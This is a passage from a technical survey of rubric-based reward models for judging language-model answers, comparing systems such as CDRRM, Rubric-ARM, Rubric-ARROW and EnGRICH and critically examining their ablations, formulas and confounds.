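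In one Rubric-RM example, a user asks for a vivid and unique character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The generator wrote three hard rules, which restate the request, and five principles, including sensory language, original expressions and a consistent tone. One answer was a single paragraph. The other ran to several paragraphs and contained a stray multiple-choice question. Rubric-RM rejected the longer answer because it broke the paragraph limit, which the generator could copy from the prompt. Two judges that don't use rubrics preferred the longer answer as more vivid or detailed.

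### CDRRM: a profile of each answer, then a short rubric

Researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities introduced the Contrast-Driven Rubric Reward Model (CDRRM) in March 2026. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenRubrics' rubrics are too long. Most have at least seven criteria, and deleting a few at random before training changed accuracy on validation pairs by less than half a point. They blame this on asking a model for a complete rubric in one step, before it has analysed the answers in detail.

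CDRRM therefore begins with a structured profile of each answer. The open model Qwen3-235B, which serves as the teacher, selects the relevant dimensions from a list of eight: instruction following, content coverage, factual accuracy, format, logical consistency, safety, conciseness and completeness. For each one it records:

- whether the answer passes, partly passes or fails, and how serious any fault is on a scale from 0 to 3
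- a claim that someone could verify, such as "omits X" rather than "is less professional"
- the passage in the answer that supports the claim
- the requirement in the prompt to which the claim relates.

For leaf answer A, an entry might mark instruction following as "fail" with a severity of 3, giving 40 words as the evidence and "in no more than 30 words" as the requirement. The quotation makes a claim easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is right. A sample profile in the team's instructions gives the length of a text about Python as roughly 150 characters, when it is nearly 500.

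The teacher then reads both profiles and writes the shortest rubric that separates the answers. Hard rules must come from serious faults in one answer or important successes in the other. Principles are only for cases that the hard rules can't decide. For the leaf prompt, the rubric might be a single hard rule, the word limit. Finally, the teacher judges the pair using its own rubric, and the team discards the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label.

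It's unclear how much the label influences the rubric before this check. The instructions tell the teacher not to assume that either answer is better because of a label. But their output template has the expected winner already filled in as "A", and the formal description marks one profile as chosen and the other as rejected.

Liu, Yang and colleagues applied this procedure to 3,000 pairs from OpenRubrics and trained a small Qwen3 model on the resulting rubrics. This generator writes a rubric directly from the prompt and both answers, without a preference label, so new answers don't need to be profiled. The team then used the trained generator to write rubrics for another 3,000 pairs, and trained a judge on critiques and verdicts that the teacher wrote for those pairs. CDRRM can also use an untrained judge. In an ablation, accuracy was lower when the teacher wrote the training rubrics without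 first profiling the answers.

### Rubrics written with the answers in view

One example in CDRRM is a request for an executive summary of LottaDigital.com, a marketing company. Response A is one complete sentence that lists the company's services and strengths. Response B is a long report with headings and numbered lists, and it breaks off after the word "Client". Without a rubric, the judge, Qwen3-8B, preferred B as more comprehensive. The generator then wrote two hard rules: the summary must be complete and not stop mid-sentence, and it must not add headings or bullet points that the user didn't request. With these rules, the judge chose A, which matched the preference label.

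The user had not mentioned unfinished sentences, headings or bullet points. Both rules describe features that the generator found in Response B. The generator had already classified B's unfinished ending as a serious fault, so the rubric contains part of the critique and the judge only had to confirm that fault.

CDRRM's rubric for a geometry problem goes further. The problem asks for the exact value of r when a circle of radius 1 touches four surrounding circles of radius r whose centres form a square. One answer gives $1/(\sqrt{2}-1)$, which equals $1+\sqrt{2}$, and the other gives a different value. The rubric includes a rule that the answer must reach $r = 1+\sqrt{2}$. The generator had to determine which answer was correct to write that rule, and determining this is most of the judge's task.

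This affects how to interpret good results from CDRRM with an untrained judge, because the trained generator does some of the judging. A generator that already favours one answer, perhaps because of its style, could write criteria that favour that answer. The rule against headings may be an example, since many executive summaries use headings and the user didn't rule them out. Neither rule covers whether the description of the company is true, and comparing two equally unreliable answers would not bring this up.

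Some CDRRM rubrics don't depend on the answers in this way. In one coding example, the user asks for a function named `int_to_mini_romank`, and the rejected answer omits the final k. A rule requiring the exact name follows from the prompt, so Rubric-RM's generator could have written it too. Seeing the answers would have helped only by drawing attention to that detail.

A generator given only the prompt can't tailor its rubric to an unexpected fault in an answer. For the executive summary, it might list only general criteria such as completeness and concision, leaving the judge to detect the broken sentence. But the same rubric can be used for any number of answers. Eight answers to one prompt form 28 pairs, so a generator like CDRRM's may need 28 rubrics to compare them all. Those rubrics can apply different standards and produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A person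 can also correct a prompt-only rubric before seeing which answers it would favour.

### Rewarding the generator through the judge

OpenRubrics and CDRRM train their small models by imitation. The generator learns to copy accepted rubrics, but neither method tests the generator's own rubrics on the small judge and feeds the result back into training. Rubric-ARM adds this feedback by using the preference label to reward both the generator and the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues, including several members of the OpenRubrics team, introduced it in February 2026 in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

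First, the generator and judge imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements, as in OpenRubrics. Reinforcement learning then pursues one objective:

$$
\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,o^*)}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,o) \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,r)} \big[\mathbf{1}[o = o^*]\big]
$$

The generator $\pi_r$ writes a rubric r from the prompt x. The judge $\pi_j$ reads the prompt, the two answers and the rubric, then writes a critique c and a verdict o. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label $o^*$ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the parameters of both models, $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$, to make matches as frequent as possible.

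Training alternates between the judge and the generator. In the judge's phase, the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per pair, which the team stores and reuses. The judge writes seven judgements of each pair and earns rewards for correct verdicts and for following the format, which requires an explanation under every criterion, an overall justification and a decision. In the generator's phase, the judge stays fixed. The generator writes six rubrics for each prompt, the judge applies each once, and a rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge then chooses the preferred answer. Both phases use GRPO, as DeepSeek-GRM does. The cycle runs three times, each on a different part of the data.

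Suppose the generator writes six rubrics for the leaf prompt. Four include the word limit and lead the judge to B, while the other two omit it and lead the judge to A. GRPO then makes rubrics with the limit more likely and rubrics without it less likely. It also makes any useless criteria in the first four rubrics more likely.

This reward avoids one weakness of the consistency filter because the generator learns only from pairs on which the choice of rubric changes the verdict. On an easy pair, the judge picks the right answer under all six rubrics, so none of them gets credit. During the generator's training phase, the judge always takes the most likely next word, so any difference in verdicts has to come from the rubrics.

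The rubric generator can still learn misleading criteria. If shorter answers win most of the training pairs, a criterion such as "avoids unnecessary elaboration" will often lead to the preferred answer, and the generator may also use it for prompts where users want detail. Xu and colleagues describe the rubric as a hidden variable, a reason for the preference that the dataset doesn't record, and compare their method to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. But the objective favours any text that helps the judge recover the label, even if that text doesn't give the annotator's actual reason.

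### Why the judge trains first

If the generator and judge changed at the same time, the same rubric could earn a reward at one step and lose it at the next, simply because the judge had changed. Taking turns removes that problem but leaves open which model should go first. Xu and colleagues argue for the judge because its updates are less noisy. With a stored rubric, the variance of the judge's gradient is

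$$
p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j \rVert^2
$$

where p is the probability that the judge recovers the label and $u_j$ is the gradient that makes the correct verdict more likely. For the generator, with $u_r$ as the gradient that makes a given rubric more likely, the variance is

$$
\mathbb{E}_r\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r \rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p\,u_r\big)
$$

The first term comes from variation in the judge's verdicts under the same rubric. The factor p(1−p) is 0.24 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, so improving the judge makes the generator's reward more reliable. The second term comes from differences between rubrics, which pull the generator in different directions. The judge doesn't have this second term while its rubric is fixed.

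The team proves that the generator's variance is higher as long as its gradient isn't too much smaller than the judge's. They justify this condition by noting that both models write texts of similar length, but they don't measure the gradients. The first term also vanishes in their setup, because the judge always gives the same verdict for the same rubric during the generator's phase. A poor judge then causes a different problem, because its consistent mistakes reward the wrong rubrics.

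Training the judge second instead of first lowered average accuracy over ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from one test, the instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2, and accuracy rose on four others. This is only modest support for training the judge first as a general rule.

Reinforcement learning also made the models faster. On 100 prompts, Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds and Rubric-RM took 105 seconds, although both use a generator and a judge with 8 billion parameters each. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Rubric-RM's longer lists of criteria.

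### Scoring one answer at a time with Rubric-ARROW

Rubric-RM, CDRRM and Rubric-ARM are pairwise. Rubric-ARROW, from May 2026, is pointwise, which suits training algorithms that need a number for every answer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, have the generator write a rubric from the prompt. The judge then reads a single answer and marks each criterion true or false. With hard rules at a weight of 3 and principles at 1, the score is

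$$
s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}
$$

where $a_k$ is 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights matter because minor criteria can add up. In one case, a different rubric system called RIFL compared two answers about the difference between birding and bird watching. An inaccurate answer won because it met the criteria for concision, organisation and tone, although the judge had flagged the inaccuracy. Tripling the weight of hard rules makes this less likely, but four principles can still outweigh one hard rule.

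True-or-false marks also produce many ties, since two good answers may satisfy every criterion. Rubric-ARROW therefore replaces $a_k$ with the difference between the probabilities that the judge assigns to "true" and "false":

$$
d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}
$$

Suppose two new answers to the leaf prompt both keep to the limit, and the rubric has one hard rule and two principles. The judge marks every criterion true for both answers, so both score 1. But its probabilities of "true" are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 for the first answer and 0.98, 0.70 and 0.60 for the second. The margins are 0.96, 0.90 and 0.80 for the first and 0.96, 0.40 and 0.20 for the second. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the scores are 0.92 and 0.70, so the first answer wins.

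Jiang and colleagues tested this on pairs from two instruction-following benchmarks. The totals below are calculated from their counts, and the last column shows the expected result of tossing a coin on the tied pairs alone.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Tied with true/false marks | Ties resolved correctly | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with a coin toss for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | 488 | 140 | 98 | 83.6% | 78.3% |
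| IFBench | 444 | 115 | 68 | 70.9% | 70.4% |

The probabilities helped on InfoBench, but on IFBench they were hardly better than breaking ties at random. They broke 59% of ties correctly and also reversed 21 correct verdicts. Jiang and colleagues used a much weaker baseline, which replaced the probabilities with random numbers on every pair and so reversed many correct verdicts that had never been tied.

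The judge scores each answer separately, so it gives no verdict to check against the preference label. The team instead has it score each answer several times and compares each score with the other answer's average. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, an average of 0.67, and the other scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.65, an average of 0.55. For the preferred answer, 0.8 and 0.7 earn a reward because they are above 0.55, but 0.5 does not. All three scores for the other answer earn a reward because they are below 0.67.

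Averaging reduces the influence of an unlucky score. If the noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for both answers, and the true gap between them is Δ, the chance that a comparison recovers the label is

$$
\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)
$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of scores per answer. When the gap equals σ, comparing two single scores succeeds 76% of the time, and comparing each score with an average of three succeeds 81% of the time.

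The generator earns +1 for a rubric if the fixed judge scores the preferred answer higher when using it, and −1 otherwise. If the successful rubrics for a prompt have at least five criteria on average, the shortest one earns +1.1 instead. Without that threshold, the bonus would keep pushing the generator towards shorter rubrics. The main text also describes a penalty for repetitive criteria, but the formula the team used in practice depends only on the number of criteria.

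### Where the supervision enters

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the reinforcement learning in Rubric-ARROW uses only preference pairs. However, both of its models are first trained on examples from stronger models. The rubrics come from OpenRubrics, and GPT-5-mini supplies the true-or-false marks for the answers. Rubric-ARROW uses the preference labels first to filter these examples and then as the reward for reinforcement learning.

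| System | What the generator sees when it assesses new answers | Who writes the first rubrics | What the label does | Is the judge trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM (OpenRubrics) | Prompt only | GPT-4.1-Mini, shown both answers and the label | Guides and filters the rubrics; filters the judge's examples | Yes, by imitation |
| CDRRM | Prompt and both answers | Qwen3-235B, from profiles of both answers | Filters the rubrics and may influence their wording | Optional, by imitation |
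| Rubric-ARM | Prompt only | Synthetic rubrics, following OpenRubrics | Rewards the generator and the judge | Yes, by imitation and then reinforcement learning |
| Rubric-ARROW | Prompt only | Taken from OpenRubrics | Filters the first examples, then rewards the generator and the judge | Yes, by imitation and then reinforcement learning |

All four systems also draw their preference pairs from the OpenRubrics collection, so they share many of its labels, including those from language models, programs and older reward models. A bias in that collection could affect all four.

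## Experiments that remove the rubric or the critique

The systems described so far combine written criteria, critiques, preference labels and text from stronger models, so their overall accuracy doesn't show what each part contributes. Researchers investigate this with ablations, in which they remove one part, keep the rest the same and measure accuracy again.

Removing a written step, such as a rubric or critique, also reduces the computation a language model does before its verdict, because the model computes more with every token it writes. If accuracy falls when a judge stops writing a rubric, the cause could be the missing criteria or the shorter text. A clean control would have the judge write something else of the same length, such as a general discussion of the answers. None of the rubric ablations below includes that control, though some come closer than others.

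### Giving criteria to untrained judges

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria help ordinary language models judge answers. They used Chat Hard, a set of 456 difficult chat pairs from RewardBench, and IFEval, the part of PPE that tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. Each judge scored the answers without criteria, with criteria it had written, and with filtered criteria. For the filtered criteria, GPT-4o wrote criteria and scored the answers four times per prompt, and the team kept the criteria from attempts whose scores matched the correct label.

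| Judge | Test set | No criteria | Own criteria | Filtered criteria from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | Chat Hard | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | IFEval | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat Hard | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | IFEval | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |

Judges generate more text when they write their own criteria, but this improved only one of four results, so extra text alone is evidently not enough to improve a judgement. Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard, or about 22 pairs, while the other three results fell slightly. The paper on a later system, C2, also reports that self-written rubrics can lower accuracy.

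The filtered criteria helped every time without requiring the judge to write more, since it received them ready-made. But the filter used the test prompts' own labels, which nobody would have when judging new answers. The last column therefore shows how much well-chosen criteria might help, and probably overstates what a working system could achieve.

Both judges received the same filtered criteria, which allows a rough comparison of the two steps. Gemma trailed GPT-4o on Chat Hard by 17 points without criteria and by 9.8 points with them. Sharing the criteria closed about two-fifths of the gap, and the rest must come from how well each model applies them.

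GPT-4o's own gain on Chat Hard was only 1.7 points, about eight pairs, even though each retained set of criteria had already led it to the right answer once. GPT-4o may have made the same mistake in all four attempts on most of the pairs it got wrong, leaving no successful criteria to keep, or criteria that work once may not reliably work again. The accuracy figures are compatible with either explanation.

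### Removing criteria from trained models

Liu and colleagues also removed the criteria from the trained DeepSeek-GRM system, so that the model went straight to its critique and scores.

| Version | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With criteria, one judgement | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Without criteria, one judgement | 82.0% | 62.8% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
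| With criteria, eight votes | 87.7% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 69.5% | 70.6% |
| Without criteria, eight votes | 83.0% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Removing the criteria lowered the average score by 2.4 points, twice the 1.2-point drop without DeepSeek-V2.5's judgements. Scores fell on all four benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, removing the criteria also shortens the text, and no version in the ablation puts other text in their place, so some of the 2.4-point drop could be an effect of length.

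Ordinary instruction data mattered more than either the criteria or the teacher's judgements. Leaving it out of the first training stage lowered average accuracy after that stage from 68.8% to 63.3%. A model seems to need to follow instructions well in general before it can be a good judge.

In the ablation, eight votes added 0.7 points with criteria and 0.5 points without them. On these figures, most of the benefit of voting comes from repeating the judgement and would be available without criteria. This gives only limited support to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that sampling many sets of criteria should make the overall judgement more accurate because each set represents a different perspective.

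In RM-R1's ablation, Chen and colleagues began with reinforcement learning alone, then told the model to write rubrics, then had it classify prompts as chat or reasoning, and finally added the teachers' judgements. They report that writing a rubric or a solution before judging improved accuracy overall, especially on chat and safety prompts. These are the prompts for which RM-R1 writes a rubric, so one would expect this pattern if the criteria themselves were helping.

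The RM-R1 paper found that longer reasoning improved the model's accuracy. Instructing the model to write a rubric first also lengthens its reasoning, so this ablation can't separate the benefit of having criteria from the benefit of reasoning for longer. On reasoning prompts, the added text is a worked solution, so any gain there is evidence that attempting the problem helps and has little to do with rubrics.

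### Better rubrics from the same size of model

The largest effect of a rubric in these studies comes from CDRRM. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared three judges based on Qwen3-8B. The first used no rubric. The second used a rubric from a generator trained on rubrics that the teacher wrote in one step, without first profiling the answers. The third used a rubric from CDRRM's generator, which was trained on rubrics based on profiles of the answers.

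| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| One-step rubric | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Contrastive rubric (CDRRM) | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

In the examples the team printed, the judge without a rubric still writes a critique, so the comparison removes the rubric but not the critique. It also removes all the text that the separate generator would have written. The missing text could explain some of the 2.6 points gained with one-step rubrics, nearly all of which came from RewardBench.

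Length is much less likely to explain the further 6.8 points gained with contrastive rubrics, because both generators write a rubric and CDRRM's teacher was prompted to make its rubrics as short as possible. The content of the rubric must account for most of that gain.

CDRRM's generator reads both answers and can do some of the judging itself, so its rubrics may contain more than criteria. On RM-Bench, where a correct answer and a wrong one may differ by a single fact, contrastive rubrics added 11.1 points and one-step rubrics added only 0.3. The larger gain might simply come from rubrics that identify the wrong fact for the judge.

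The ablation lacks a useful control, which is to have the trained generator pick the better answer itself. If it were right about 86% of the time, the criteria would mainly pass on a decision the generator could have made alone. Without this control, the 9.4-point gap between the top and bottom rows combines the effect of having criteria with that of adding a trained model that examines the answers. The 76.4% baseline is also disputable, because other papers report different results for judges without rubrics.

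### Deleting some of the criteria

CDRRM includes a masking experiment that tests whether a long rubric needs all its criteria. Liu, Yang and colleagues took training data with older-style rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria. They randomly deleted a few criteria, along with the parts of the critique about them, and retrained the reward model on what was left.

| Training data | Validation accuracy | Change |
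|---|---|---|
| Complete rubrics | 95.65% | |
| Condition "Del 0" | 95.70% | +0.05 |
| Condition "Del 1" | 95.23% | −0.42 |
| Condition "Del 2" | 95.37% | −0.28 |

The labels don't quite match the description of the test, in which the team deleted between one and three criteria. Either way, accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points, and it didn't fall steadily as the team deleted more criteria. The deletions shortened the training text as well as the rubric, so such a small drop counts against the idea that any additional text improves a judgement.

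The test is weaker evidence about criteria than it appears. A rubric that loses two of its seven criteria still has five, and these may overlap with the missing two. Removing a criterion can also only matter on pairs that the judge might get wrong without it, and the model's accuracy of more than 95% on the validation pairs suggests that most were easy. That would be expected if the pairs came from a collection that had already passed a consistency filter.

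Training on shorter rubrics also differs from judging with them. The team didn't delete the word limit from a finished rubric to see whether the same judge's verdict changed. For the autumn-leaves prompt, deleting "explains the cause correctly" would have no effect because both answers satisfy it, while deleting the word limit could reverse the result. An average over random deletions would hide how much the word limit matters.

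### Critiques without a rubric

The main evidence that the critique helps comes from reward models that predate generated rubrics. These models critique an answer in writing and then give it a numerical score, without first listing criteria.

The simplest way to add critiques is to have another model write them. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), Ye and colleagues trained scalar reward models to read an answer together with such a critique. A reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 64.3% on Chat Hard without critiques and 70.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. With critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model, it scored 49.3%, about the level of guessing, so poor critiques can reduce accuracy.

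A stronger base model gained less on the same test. A reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter Command model scored 69.3% on Chat Hard without critiques and between 66.7% and 69.5% with critiques from three different models. On the PandaLM benchmark, the same critiques raised its accuracy from 36.8% to between 43.8% and 45.8%.

Critique-out-Loud reward models, also from 2024, write the critique themselves. In this semi-scalar design, the model first learns to imitate critiques from a stronger teacher, and a scoring layer then outputs a number based on the answer and the critique. Other teams have since trained this design and a scalar model on the same preference data, which gives a fairer comparison than scores from separate papers.

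One of those comparisons comes from Meta. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, introduced a related design called Critic-RM that needs no teacher. It starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the usual preference pairs, and works as follows:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a score from 1 to 10.
2. The team keeps a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score.
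3. The model refines the critiques that remain, either by summarising them or by rating them and keeping the best two.
4. The model learns to write these critiques and to predict a reward from the answer and critique together.

In the last step, Yu and colleagues trained the model on both critiques and scoring. Models benefit from practising on varied critiques, but a scoring layer overfits if it sees the same pairs too often. They therefore trained only on critiques in the first pass through the data and gradually shifted the emphasis to scoring in the second. Critic-RM's final score comes from the scoring layer, while the scores from 1 to 10 serve only to filter the training data.

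| Reward model, same preference pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no critique | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Scalar, reads another model's critique | 97.6% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
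| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

Critic-RM is 3.2 or 4.1 points more accurate than the scalar model, depending on how it refines the critiques. (The paper reports these gains as "3.7%–4.7%", relative to the scalar model's accuracy.) More than half of the improvement comes from safety prompts, and accuracy on ordinary chat falls slightly. Both versions of Critic-RM also beat the scalar model on three datasets that differ from the training data, by 1.1 to 4.6 points.

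All of these gains are confounded with length, since the scalar model writes nothing and the others write a full critique of every answer. The comparison between Critic-RM and Critique-out-Loud is more informative because both write critiques before scoring. Critic-RM was 2.0 to 2.9 points better, which Yu and colleagues attribute to filtering and refining its critiques. Accuracy also dropped when they left out the filter. But the filter discards whole preference pairs, so it may help partly by removing wrong labels.

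DeepSeek's comparison showed less benefit from critiques. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt Critique-out-Loud on Gemma 2, it averaged 68.7% over four benchmarks, and a scalar model with the same base and preference data averaged 68.6%. The critique raised accuracy by 5.5 points on RMB but lowered it by 4.3 points on PPE's correctness part. Liu and colleagues couldn't filter the critiques by verdict because the critiques had no scores attached. Together with Meta's results, this suggests that a critique is worth the extra text only if it is good.

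### Supervising the critique itself

If the quality of the critique matters, training should reward it as well as the verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human-written critiques to reward a judge for its reasons.

Their training data contained 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which came with a human critique. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model that served as the teacher, turned each human critique into a list of key points that a sound critique of that pair ought to cover. A rubric generator then learned to write such lists for new pairs. In EnGRICH, then, the rubric assesses the judge's critique, whereas in other systems it assesses the answers. A separate verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's quality is

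$$
q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}
$$

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. For the leaf answers, the points might be that A breaks the word limit, that B keeps to it, and that both give the right cause. A critique that says only "Both are accurate, but B reads better" matches one point and misses two, so q = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If it also claimed that A was within the limit, one missing point would become an incorrect one, and q would fall to 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4.

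A judgement earns 1 plus a multiple of q if its verdict is right and nothing otherwise, however good its critique. If every judgement in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so the judge would learn nothing from that pair. The training program then picks one of these judgements and asks the judge to revise it, supplying the key points and the verifier's marks but not the preferred answer. This differs from hinted sampling, which tells the model which answer to defend.

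Li and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning on preference labels alone. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 65.9% to 69.2% for a judge based on Qwen3-4B, and from 67.4% to 70.3% for one based on Gemma3-12B. The judge doesn't use the rubric generator or verifier when it assesses new answers. The Qwen judges trained with each method wrote critiques of similar length, so the gains are unlikely to come from longer critiques.

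The ablation on Gemma3-12B also measured how often a correct verdict came with an unreliable critique. GPT-5.5 compared each critique with a human one and counted it as unreliable if the two agreed on no more than half of the core argument. The average accuracies below are calculated from the seven benchmark results.

| Version of EnGRICH | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques |
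|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No reward for critique quality | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No guided revision | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Rubric generator fixed after its initial training | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Critique supervision only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |

Rewarding critique quality raised accuracy by 2.2 points and cut the share of unreliable critiques by a third. But the accuracy in the last row is no higher than that of the Gemma judge trained on labels alone. Human critiques improved accuracy only after the rubric generator extended their standards to the other 48,000 pairs. Simply imitating the human critiques lowered the Qwen judge's accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4%.

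EnGRICH is the best evidence here that improving the critique improves the verdict. Its method requires extra supervision, because someone has to write the critiques and a strong model has to interpret them. It also doesn't completely isolate the critique's effect, because guided revision helps the judge find correct verdicts it would otherwise have missed.

### Whether the score follows from the critique

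An accurate critique might still have little influence on the score. In DeepSeek-GRM's programming example, the model generated tailored weights but did not use them in scoring. The studies above provide some evidence of how common this might be, though none was designed to measure it.

The most direct sign of a disconnect between critique and score comes from DeepSeek's version of Critique-out-Loud, where averaging the scores from eight different critiques raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scores hardly varying "even though the critique has changed a lot". The scoring layer also takes the answer as input, so the score could depend mostly on that. Or the eight critiques may have reached the same conclusion in different words, in which case the scores should agree. At Meta, averaging over 32 critiques raised Critique-out-Loud's accuracy from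 87.6% to 88.5%, so those scores must have varied at least somewhat with the critiques.

EnGRICH's results show that a judge can reach the right verdict with an unsound critique. Without the reward for critique quality, about a quarter of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had unreliable critiques. This may overstate the problem, because a critique also counts as unreliable if it gives a good reason that the human annotator didn't mention. The stronger evidence is that higher accuracy didn't always come with better critiques. Holding the rubric generator fixed gave lower accuracy than removing the critique reward, but fewer unreliable critiques.

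Changing the rubric has a clearer effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-GRM's own criteria with the filtered ones from GPT-4o, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points on both Chat Hard and IFEval. On Chat Hard that is a net loss of about six pairs, but many more verdicts could have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

In one CDRRM example, the judge compared the same two answers without a rubric and with two different rubrics. The user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or a back-end language. One answer is a short paragraph, and the other is longer, with headings and lists, but breaks off mid-sentence. The judge chose the longer answer both without a rubric and with a one-step rubric, whose three factual rules both answers satisfied. With CDRRM's rubric, which required a complete answer with a clear conclusion, the judge chose the short answer, which matched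 the label.

The rubric evidently changed that verdict, but part of the judge's critique is doubtful. It includes the claim that the longer answer has no conclusion, although that answer's final paragraph begins "In summary" and describes JavaScript as suited to both roles. Liu, Yang and colleagues chose the example to show their method at its best, so we can't tell from it how often a new rubric changes a verdict.

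None of these studies removes the critique while keeping the rubric. The closest is CDRRM's comparison of an untrained judge with one trained on the teacher's critiques and verdicts, both using the same generator. Training raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 87.0% with the 8-billion-parameter models and from 87.6% to 88.3% with the 14-billion-parameter ones. But both judges write critiques, and the training also taught the judge which answers to prefer, so the experiment can't show how accurate a judge would be if it went straight from the rubric to the verdict.

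None of them edits a finished critique to see whether the verdict changes, either. For the leaf prompt, a researcher could keep the rubric and both answers fixed, change "40 words, ten over the limit" to "28 words, within the limit" in the critique, and have the judge continue from there. If the judge then preferred A, the critique would be influencing the verdict. If it still chose B, it would be relying on something else, and correcting a mistake in the critique might not correct the score.

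## Learning a fixed rubric from 70 preference pairs

The rubric generators write new criteria for every prompt, and their developers trained them on thousands of preference pairs. A developer could instead write one rubric for all prompts and give it to an ordinary language model, which judges answers without further training. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), by researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group, derives such a rubric from 70 preference pairs. With that rubric, a judge with 8 billion parameters scored higher on RewardBench 2 than a reward model of the same size that, by the team's count, was trained on 26 million pairs. Taken at face value, this is very strong evidence that rubrics reduce the need for preference data.

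### Why criteria might need fewer labels than weights

The argument for using so few pairs is that a pretrained judge can already interpret the criteria. To learn about word limits, a scalar reward model needs enough pairs in which the limit decides the preference. With a pretrained judge, labels are needed only to determine that "Respect any length limit in the prompt" belongs in the rubric and that another criterion, such as "Use technical vocabulary," doesn't. The judge can then apply the length criterion to limits on lines, slides or minutes, even if every limit in the training pairs was a number of words.

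*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which applies the idea to image generators, turns the choice of criteria into a statistical problem. A judge marks both images in each preference pair under every candidate criterion. If $\Delta s_j$ is the difference between the two marks under criterion j, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the chance that people prefer the first image is

$$
P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_j \Delta s_j}}
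$$

The method again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of marks as the score. Fitting pushes most weights to zero, and the team drops the corresponding criteria. A model then proposes new criteria based on the pairs that are hard to rank with the current rubric. The preference labels have to determine a modest number of weights, compared with billions in a scalar reward model.

Scalar reward models, like rubric-based ones, start from pretrained language models, so their weights already contain much of the same knowledge, and a model with more weights doesn't necessarily need more labels. The more important difference is that a rubric limits what can be learned from the labels. This limit helps when a few plain sentences can cover the reasons for people's choices. When they can't, more labels won't improve the rubric beyond what such sentences can express, though they could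 still improve a scalar model.

### Proposing, testing and revising criteria

Auto-Rubric uses Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for every step of writing the rubric. It draws preference pairs in batches of ten from a pool of 4,626, part of the human-labelled dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The procedure for each pair is as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, both answers, the label and the annotators' comments, and proposes a few criteria.
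2. It judges the pair using those criteria, this time without the label.
3. If it picks the wrong answer, it rewrites the criteria with the failed version in view and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

For the autumn-leaves pair, the first criteria might require a full explanation of the cause, so the judge would choose the 40-word answer. The revised criteria would probably add the word limit, and the judge would then choose the 22-word answer.

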